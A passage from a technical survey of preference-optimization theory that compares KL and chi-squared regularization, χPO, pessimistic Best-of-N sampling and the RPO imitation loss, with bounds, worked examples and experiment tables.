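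Wu, Yang and colleagues did not test this regime in their experiments. They compared greedy learning with methods that favor uncertain responses in an online simulation with six possible responses. The greedy method performed similarly, with slightly higher cumulative loss. They set $\beta=1$, so no response could become more than 2.7 times as likely as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### Decisions over many steps

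Rewards can also depend on a sequence of actions. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies problems in which the same action can lead to different states by chance. Text generation alone has no such randomness, since each token is added to the text so far, but a conversation does if the user's replies are unpredictable. The learner observes a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, so the total reward can be as large as the horizon $H$, the effective number of steps.

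The regularized loss is again $\beta$ times a KL divergence, this time between the distributions of entire paths. Pessimism adds up along a path too. If $Z$ is the total amount by which a pessimistic learner underestimates the rewards and future values on a path, Liu proves that

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\min\left\{\frac{Z^2}{\beta},\,Z\right\}\right].$$

The squared term gives the fast rate when errors are small compared with $\beta$, and the linear term limits the loss when they are large.

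Let $K$ be the number of state–action pairs and $C$ the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ visits a pair and how often the data do. For $C\ge4$ and small enough $\varepsilon$, Liu proves that every method needs on the order of

$$\frac{KCH^3}{\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$$

samples on some problems. A pessimistic method matches this up to logarithmic factors if $\beta\ge1.4H$ and the state–action pairs in the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That is a strong penalty. Without random transitions, it would allow no path to become more than about twice as likely as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For smaller $\beta$, Liu proves a bound with $H^4$ in place of $H^3$, which improves to $H^3$ once the data contain enough samples of every relevant pair.

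Random transitions also weaken the coverage that regularization provides. When transitions are deterministic, $\pi^*$ makes no path more than $e^{H/\beta}$ times as likely as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, because the log-ratio depends only on the path's total reward. With random transitions, the log-ratio has an extra term for each step, which is positive whenever the next state is worse than expected. The ratio can therefore be much larger on an unlucky path.

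Liu shows that coverage still follows a power law. If an event along a path has probability $p$ under $\pi^*$, its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at least

$$e^{-c_1H/\beta}\,p^{\,1+c_2H/\beta},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. With both constants set to 1 and $\beta=H$, an event that happens 1% of the time under $\pi^*$ would happen at least 0.004% of the time under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The deterministic limit would guarantee 0.37%. Rare events therefore lose proportionally more coverage than common ones.

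For $\beta\ge1.4H$, this power law lets the pessimistic method learn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s own data without a separate coverage assumption. The number of samples is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ with exponent $1+c_2H/\beta$, so it grows faster than $1/\varepsilon$. Liu also proves that on some problems the power law increases the number of samples by a factor polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study a method that updates its estimate of an action's long-term value after each transition. In problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, their method without pessimism needs about

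$$\frac{e^{H(H+1)/\beta}\,H^8SAC}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

samples, where $C$ again measures the coverage of $\pi^*$. Subtracting confidence widths removes the exponential and reduces $H^8$ to $H^7$. With $H=10$, the exponential factor is about 60,000 at $\beta=10$ and $6\times10^{47}$ at $\beta=1$. Both versions have a $1/\varepsilon$ rate, so pessimism improves only the factor multiplying it, though by an enormous amount. The factor $H^7$ is still far above the $H^3$ in Liu's bounds.

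Hao and colleagues do not require the data to come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the KL penalty guarantees coverage only when it does. Data from another policy must include every action that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can take in each state that $\pi^*$ visits, because $\pi^*$ gives all of those actions some probability. Preference datasets built from other models' responses may not meet this condition.

### When pessimism is needed

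For fixed $\beta$ and data from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a learner making a single decision can reach the $1/\varepsilon$ rate without pessimism. If $\beta$ is comparable to the reward range $R$, the plug-in method's exponential factor is modest, and pessimism improves only constants. When $\beta$ is much smaller than $R$, the plug-in method may need exponentially many labels before the fast rate takes effect.

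Liu proves that this can happen even when each label is a numerical rating. In the construction, one state has about $n/H$ actions, many of which appear only rarely in the data. When $\beta$ is below roughly $H/\log n$, the plug-in method can lose a constant fraction of $H$, even though the data cover the optimum well. The pessimistic method does not fail on this problem. Only one decision matters, so the failure does not come from errors building up over many steps. Liu notes that the result supports, for ratings, Song and colleagues' conjecture that covering the comparator alone is not enough for KL-regularized training.

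The threshold for a single decision is similar to the previous section's threshold of about $R/\log n$ for the true reward. When the goal is the regularized value, $\beta$ stays fixed, so the threshold falls below it with enough data. But $\beta$ has to shrink as data accumulate if the goal is the true reward, and the threshold then falls too slowly for the plug-in method to achieve a fast rate.

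Values of $\beta$ used in practice can be far below the threshold. Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments included $\beta=0.05$, for which the limit on the density ratio is $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, if learned rewards span two units. The general guarantee for plug-in methods is then too weak to be useful. Pessimism gives a much better guarantee if the data cover $\pi^*$ well. But if $\pi^*$ favors responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never gives, the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$ can be nearly as large as that limit, and a pessimistic method may need just as much data as a plug-in method.

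## Chi-squared regularization as implicit pessimism

A KL penalty fails as pessimism because KL divergence can stay small even when a policy moves to responses the data barely cover. Huang and colleagues instead penalize the chi-squared divergence, which bounds how much the reward error can grow as the policy moves away from the data, so the learner gets the benefit of a confidence width without computing one.

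### How the penalty cancels the error

With the factor of one-half that Huang and colleagues include, the divergence is $D(\pi)=\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=(C^\pi-1)/2$. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the mean squared error in the learned reward gap between two responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is of order $1/n$ if the reward class contains the truth. The earlier inequality for pairs of responses then becomes

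$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r-r^*]\Big|\le\epsilon\sqrt{D(\pi)}.$$

Suppose $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta D(\pi)$. Applying the inequality to both the comparator and the learned policy gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon\sqrt{D(\pi^*)}+\beta D(\pi^*)+\Big[\epsilon\sqrt{D(\hat\pi)}-\beta D(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket contains everything that depends on the learned policy. Its first part is the possible overestimate and its second is the penalty. The penalty grows faster, so the bracket never exceeds $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far $\hat\pi$ moves. Therefore

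$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon\sqrt{D(\pi^*)}+\underbrace{\beta D(\pi^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta}}_{\text{overoptimization}}.$$

The last two terms are of order $\beta C^{\pi^*}$ and $1/(\beta n)$. Increasing $\beta$ makes it harder for the learner to reach good policies but limits how much it can exploit errors. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and a comparator with $C^{\pi^*}=3$, the bound is 0.11 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.02 at $\beta=0.005$ and 0.26 at $\beta=0.0001$.

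The penalty acts as pessimism because the penalized value, measured relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, exceeds the true value by at most $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$. This bound is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy the learner chooses.

A KL penalty lacks this property. In the earlier example, a policy raises one response's probability from one in a million to 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this could inflate the policy's estimated value by 0.01. At $\beta=0.01$, the KL penalty is 0.0008, too small to offset that inflation, while the chi-squared penalty is 0.5.

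### From the penalty to χPO

The chi-squared penalty also changes the form of the optimal policy. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,a)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio is linear in the reward instead of exponential. If rewards span a range $R$, it is at most $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

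However, every response with a reward below $\lambda(x)$ gets probability zero, so the policy no longer reveals how bad each one is. This prevents the step that DPO relies on, which is solving for the reward in terms of the policy. Huang and colleagues restore it by penalizing the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. With $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the mixed penalty is the average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of

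$$f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z,\qquad f'(z)=z+\log z.$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, so $r-\beta f'(z)$ must be the same for every response to a prompt. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero, which keeps every probability positive. Writing $\phi(z)=z+\log z$,

$$r(x,a)=\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right)+\text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

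The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, as it does for DPO. Substituting this reward into the likelihood gives χPO, short for chi-squared preference optimization:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\log\sigma\left(\operatorname{clip}_{2R}\left[\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+\mid x)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_-\mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

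The clip keeps the implied reward gap between $-2R$ and $2R$. Apart from the clip, χPO differs from DPO only in replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$.

This loss is still pessimistic, although it contains no explicit penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that any policy with positive probabilities maximizes the mixed objective for the reward it implies, $\beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the three-term argument applies to χPO with that implied reward as $\hat r$. The added KL term never exceeds twice the chi-squared divergence, so it changes only the constants, and the guarantee holds even if the KL term's weight is tiny.

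### The four-response example again

In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, the learner may mistakenly give the bad response a reward of 1. The table shows the effect of the mixed penalty in that case and repeats the losses under a KL penalty alone.

| β | Probability of safe response | Probability of bad response | Loss, mixed penalty | Loss, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
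| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.017 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.029 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the bad response gets 2.9% of the probability instead of 60%, and the loss is 0.033. The mixed penalty does worse when $\beta$ is large because it is stronger at the same $\beta$. A fairer comparison uses each method's best setting, where the losses are about 0.02 and 0.08.

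The gap widens with more data. In the two-prompt version with a million comparisons, the best KL penalty loses 0.0057, while the mixed penalty at $\beta=0.001$ loses about 0.00006. The mixed penalty does better because a $\beta$ small enough for the second prompt still gives the bad response little probability on the first.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for χPO uses the standard setting, in which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates both responses and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with true rewards between 0 and $R$, where $R\ge1$. It also assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the loss. Two further assumptions concern the policy class:

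- **Policy realizability.** $\Pi$ contains the policy that maximizes the mixed objective for the true reward. This policy depends on $\beta$.
- **Bounded implicit rewards.** For every policy in $\Pi$, every prompt and every pair of responses, the implied rewards $\beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ differ by at most $V$, where $V\ge R$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator satisfies

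$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

As explained earlier, the best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coverage, which developers do not know.

The number of comparisons the theorem requires grows exponentially with the reward range $R$. If $V=2R$, raising $R$ from 1 to 3 multiplies that number by about 27,000. Huang and colleagues regard the exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The proof's constants are also large. With $R=1$, $V=2$, $C^{\pi^*}=2$ and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=10$, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only after about 2.6 billion comparisons. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the loss scales, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

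Bounding the implicit rewards limits every density ratio in $\Pi$ to about $V/\beta$, which may look like assuming all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues reply that any class of rewards between 0 and $R$ generates a policy class that satisfies both assumptions with $V\le2R$. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding class would contain ratios as large as $e^{R/\beta}$. This answers the theoretical objection, but an actual language model's probabilities may not satisfy the limit. Their alternative, χ²-RLHF, fits an explicit reward model and then maximizes it with a smoothed chi-squared penalty. Its bound does not involve $V$, but the method needs additional prompts, which can be unlabelled, and a policy optimizer such as PPO.

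Coverage here is measured by density ratios, so the guarantee also does not account for how a reward model can generalize from related responses. Some other pessimistic methods benefit from this generalization, but Huang and colleagues say their techniques do not appear able to.

The assumption that the data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fails more visibly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. The probabilities those models assigned to their responses are often unavailable, so developers cannot just use them in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ often gives a response that none of those models gives, the chi-squared penalty on that response is small even though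 its learned reward is a guess.

### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues also tested χPO in the summarization experiment in which DPO deteriorated with longer training. They used the same 1-billion-parameter model for both methods, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
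| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best settings are statistically indistinguishable, at 56.5% and 55.8%. χPO was clearly more robust to long training and weak regularization, though its performance also declined after four passes at $\beta=0.05$. Part of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty, because χPO stayed closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at the same $\beta$.

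The experiment was small, with three random seeds and 512 test prompts, and it mostly tested a modified algorithm. Large density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so the researchers used the link $z^\alpha+\gamma\log z$, with clipping, and searched over two values each of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Their listed settings suggest that only the two-pass run at $\beta=0.05$ used the full chi-squared link and that the others used $\alpha=1/4$. With rewards spanning one unit and $\beta=0.05$, the full link limits density ratios to 21. The limit is about 190,000 with $\alpha=1/4$ and 490 million with a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues state that the weaker link has a similar guarantee with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

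A later test of the chi-squared link had mixed results. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) used it as a baseline, trained it with the same settings as DPO, and used GPT-4 as the judge. In dialogue, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it won 53.5% of comparisons with the responses annotators had preferred, against 48.5% for DPO, but its outputs were less varied by two of the three measures. In summarization, with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it won 46.0%, against 47.0% for DPO. Neither comparison repeated the long training runs in which χPO had its largest advantage. The near-tie between the two penalties in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues is also inconclusive.

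### When coverage disappears from the bound

If the chi-squared penalty is part of the objective, even a plug-in method needs no coverage condition. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any penalty whose function $f$ is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some $\alpha>0$. The chi-squared function satisfies this with $\alpha=1$, but the KL function $z\log z$ does not, because its curvature, $1/z$, approaches zero as the density ratio $z$ grows.

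For chi-squared, a method that optimizes the learned reward reaches a regularized loss of $\varepsilon$ with about $\log|\mathcal R|/(\beta\varepsilon)$ ratings, and no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The proof shows that

$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],$$

where $J_\beta$ now subtracts the chi-squared cost and $\pi_\beta^*$ is its optimum. In the corresponding inequality for KL, the average is under a policy between the optimum and the learned policy. Here it is under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because an error in a response's reward changes its probability by at most an amount proportional to its reference probability. In simulations with 100 responses, the loss was nearly the same for three very different reference policies once the sample was large enough.

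This does not mean the learner can find good responses without coverage. Zhao and colleagues explain that both $\pi_\beta^*$ and $\hat\pi$ stay close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the four-response example, the good response has a reward of 1 but a reference probability of 0.005. Even a learner who knew the true rewards would give it only 2.9% of the time under the mixed penalty at $\beta=0.1$. That policy would have no regularized loss, but its average reward would be just under 0.5.

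Coverage returns as soon as the comparison is in true reward. The earlier argument for KL carries over, and for any comparator $\pi$ it gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]+\beta\,\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

With the best $\beta$, the right side equals $\sqrt{(C^\pi-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\hat r-r^*)^2]}$. This has the same dependence on coverage and the same slow rate as the bound for χPO.

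### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Developers can also optimize a learned reward without training the policy, by using it to choose among $N$ sampled responses (Best-of-$N$ sampling). In the four-response example with the wrong reward, this method overoptimizes as $N$ grows.

| Responses drawn | Chance of returning the bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
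| 1 | 0.5% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.003 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off for a single prompt. They take the reward model as given, with mean squared error $\epsilon^2$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the error can come from misspecification as well as from too few comparisons. For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough $N$, the loss is at most about

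$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{N}+\sqrt{N\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's. The second rises because selecting the best of $N$ can make a response up to $N$ times as likely, which raises the possible error.

With the best choice of $N$, Best-of-$N$ has a loss of about $(C^{\pi^*}\epsilon^2)^{1/3}$. No algorithm can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\epsilon^2}$. Ignoring constants, these rates are 0.12 and 0.04 when $C^{\pi^*}=16$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. On some problems, Best-of-$N$ cannot achieve the square-root rate at any $N$, but it can when the comparator's average and largest density ratios are both small.

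Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the chi-squared optimum given earlier. It first draws $N$ responses and uses their rewards to estimate $\lambda(x)$. It then draws new responses, accepts each with probability proportional to $\max\{0,\hat r-\lambda\}$, and returns the first one accepted. In the four-response example at $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.31. When the sampler draws the bad response, it always accepts it. It accepts the safe one 28% of the time it is drawn and always rejects the others. It needs about seven draws on average and returns the bad response only 3.5% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.48. That is about what Best-of-$N$ achieves at its best $N$, but a larger budget doesn't make the sampler worse.

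In general, about $1/\beta$ draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas simulating a KL-regularized policy this way can take $e^{1/\beta}$. The loss is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\epsilon^2}+\beta C^{\pi^*}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{\beta},$$

however large $N$ becomes. Setting $\beta=\epsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ matches the lower bound, though developers know neither quantity in advance. The guarantee does not rule out all decline, because performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall to it.

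Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-$N$ used 8,192 responses.

| Reward model | Parameters | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-$N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | 0.9 | −5.6 |
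| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 12.4 | 13.1 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model, with which heavy sampling lowered accuracy below the reference model's. Across the three benchmarks, the pessimistic sampler had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic sampler, because the researchers reported results for its best $\beta$ but did not tune $N$ for Best-of-$N$. They suspect that the tasks narrowed the gap between the two methods. When every answer is either right or wrong, a policy that spreads its probability over the correct answers in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has the same density ratio on all of them. Its average and largest ratios are then equal, and Best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen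 $N$ is already close to optimal.

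## Optimizing against the worst plausible reward

Pessimism over a set of rewards uses what can be learned from the comparisons about related responses, whereas a chi-squared penalty measures only how far a policy moves from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The learner keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, values each policy by the least favourable of them, and picks the policy with the highest such value. For linear rewards, the set is an ellipsoid and the penalty has a closed form. Neural networks have no such closed form, so several methods replace the search for the least favourable reward with a training loss.

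### The set of plausible rewards

Zhan and colleagues define the set by likelihood. Write $\ell_n(r)=\sum\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_+)-r(x,a_-)\big)$ for the log-likelihood of all $n$ comparisons. With a slack $\zeta>0$ and a baseline policy $\pi_b$, the set and the learned policy are

$$\mathcal R_n=\Big\{r\in\mathcal R:\;\ell_n(r)\ge\max_{r'\in\mathcal R}\ell_n(r')-\zeta\Big\},\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R_n}\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]\big).$$

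The baseline plays the same role as in the linear case.

Suppose annotators prefer one response to another in 73 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap is 0.99, and with a slack of 3 the set contains every gap from 0.46 to 1.57. With 10,000 comparisons split the same way, it contains only gaps from 0.94 to 1.05. After a single comparison, it contains every gap above −2.9, so the losing response may well be the better one.

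If $\zeta$ is about $\log(N/\delta)$, where $N$ again measures the size of the reward class, the true reward belongs to $\mathcal R_n$ with high probability. As with lower confidence bounds, the learned policy's error then drops out, and the loss is at most the amount by which some reward in the set undervalues the comparator relative to the baseline. Every reward in the set has a small average error on the data, and the pair coefficient $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi^*)$ from the section on coverage, with $\pi_b$ as its reference, converts this into an error under the comparator:

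$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le c\,\kappa\,C_{\mathcal R}(\pi^*)\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic function across the possible reward gaps. Widening the reward range from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 870.

The theorem assumes that $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, that rewards are bounded, and that labels follow Bradley–Terry or another known increasing function of the reward gap. The responses need not come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As in the linear case, the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever the set contains the true reward. Zhan and colleagues also prove that, for large $n$, every method has a worst-case expected loss of at least a constant times $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$ over problems whose largest density ratio is at most $C$. The upper bound's dependence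 on coverage and data is therefore nearly optimal.

### Why a network's set cannot be searched

The learner cannot enumerate the plausible rewards when the reward model has a billion parameters. The likelihood constraint defines an irregular region of parameter space, and the learner would have to find the worst reward in that region for every candidate policy. Gradient descent can find a bad reward there but cannot certify that it is the worst, and the guarantee depends on finding the worst. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step is computationally hard in general.

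They suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty and training two networks against each other. Each update to the reward network lowers the score of a response sampled from the policy, raises the score of a response from the baseline, and improves the fit to one comparison. The policy network learns to produce responses that the reward network scores higher. This is feasible, but they give no sample-complexity guarantee for it.

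### From a constraint to an imitation loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a similar penalized problem and remove the reward network altogether. Let $L(r)=-\ell_n(r)/n$ be the average loss on the comparisons. They add a KL cost and solve

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{L(r)+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\}.$$

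The adversary chooses a reward that gives the policy a low value, but it incurs a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly. The chosen reward stays close to the best fit when $\alpha$ is small and can move further from it as $\alpha$ grows.

Now swap the order, so that the adversary commits to a reward and the policy responds. The best response to a reward $r$ is the familiar KL-regularized optimum $\pi_r$, and its regularized value is the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ into the baseline term cancels the intractable $\log Z$:

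$$\mathbb E_x[\beta\log Z(x)]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

The reference probabilities inside this average do not depend on $r$, so they drop out of the minimization. What remains is a single loss for the policy:

$$\min_\pi\;L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_b}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid x)\big].$$

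The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Developers had already been adding it to DPO as a practical fix. Liu and colleagues call their version regularized preference optimization (RPO) and usually use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline.

In their smallest example, the only comparison is one in which A beats B. DPO's loss ignores unseen responses, so it allows any split of probability between A and an unseen response C. Adding a term that imitates A removes this ambiguity. Changing $\beta$ would not, because it only rescales each comparison's gradient, while the imitation term changes the gradient's direction.

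For the max-min problem, before the swap, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in true reward. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and ignoring factors that depend on the reward range and the size of $\mathcal R$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{C_{\mathcal R}(\pi^*)^2+1+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n}.$$

The coefficient now appears squared because $\alpha$ is set without knowing the comparator's coverage. Setting $\beta$ without that knowledge weakens the χPO guarantee in the same way. If the coefficient is 10, the bound requires about 100 times as many comparisons as the constrained version, even without counting the KL term.

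### Experiments with the imitation loss

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. One started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and was trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and was trained on a mixed dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. They set $\alpha=0.005$ after checking results on held-out prompts and otherwise kept DPO's settings. The win rates below come from GPT-4's judgements on 150 further prompts.

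| Model | Method | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench score | Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DPO | 77.3% | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| Mistral | RPO | 79.0% | 7.38 | 23.3% |
| Gemma | DPO | 67.3% | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| Gemma | RPO | 71.7% | 7.92 | 15.5% |

RPO was slightly ahead on every measure. In direct comparisons it beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. If each of the 150 judgements were a coin flip, RPO would still win at least 56% of them about 8% of the time. RPO also kept the log-probability of the preferred responses well above DPO's. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of less overoptimization, but it is weak evidence because minimizing the added loss directly pushes these log-probabilities up.

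Rashidinejad and Tian later compared the two losses on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and found that adding the imitation loss lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval score in three of four settings. The largest drop, from 22.5% to 19.1%, came on UltraFeedback, the dataset where Liu and colleagues had found their clearest gain. Scores on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, fell in the same three settings.

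### When the swap fails

The max and min cannot always be swapped. The adversary does at least as well by choosing the reward after seeing the policy as by committing to one first. Liu and colleagues prove that the two orders give the same policy if the reward class is compact and satisfies a condition close to convexity. A convex class contains the average of any two of its members. Linear rewards satisfy this, but a fixed neural network architecture generally does not.

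Huang and colleagues show what can go wrong, using the four-response example from the section on KL penalties. The example's two candidate reward functions differ only in which of two rare responses gets reward 1 and which gets 0. The data may contain neither response.

If the adversary moves second, it can choose the reward function under which whichever rare response the policy favors is worthless. The best policy therefore treats the two rare responses alike, as if each were worth 0.5, and gives the safe response most of the time. If the adversary moves first, it must commit to one of the two reward functions. The policy can achieve the same regularized value under either, so the adversary may commit to the wrong one, and the policy then favors the bad response. The table gives the resulting loss relative to always choosing the safe response, for $n=100$.

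| β | Max-min policy | Swapped policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |

The imitation loss cannot help here at any weight. If the baseline is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives the two rare responses equally often, the two candidate policies have the same imitation loss. The earlier two-prompt lower bound also applies to this method. With at least 75 comparisons, the value $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ in Liu and colleagues' theorem falls in the range where that bound does not shrink as the data grow.

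The proof breaks ties unfavourably, but the failure does not depend on ties. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the bad response 0.49% of the time and the good one 0.51%. At $\beta=0.1$, the swapped method then strictly prefers the wrong reward, because the adversary minimizes the regularized value and a large reward adds less to that value when it is on a rarer response.

Adding the average of the two reward functions to the class would repair the example. The average fits the data just as well and limits the policy to a lower value, so the adversary would commit to it and both orders would give the same policy. How much the counterexample matters for language models depends on whether their implicit rewards can be averaged. Averaging the implicit rewards of two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ gives a policy proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}$, computed over whole responses. A network producing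 this policy one token at a time would have to account for every possible continuation at each step. Huang and colleagues call the convexity condition unrealistic, which is true if the condition must hold exactly.

A large network might still come close, since it is far more flexible than a class with two members, and indifference between two responses missing from the data is not difficult to represent. But flexibility also tends to weaken the theorem's bound, because a class rich enough to be nearly convex has a larger $N$ and usually a larger coverage coefficient. If the class contained every function, the coefficient would depend only on density ratios. The counterexample thus shows that the proof does not carry over to neural networks, but not that the imitation loss usually fails on them.

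Huang and colleagues were surprised that an optimistic online method, which reverses the sign of the imitation term, needs no convexity. This method maximizes the value over both the policy and the reward, and two maximizations can always be swapped, whereas swapping a maximum with a minimum requires a condition such as convexity.

### Penalizing rewards that promise too much

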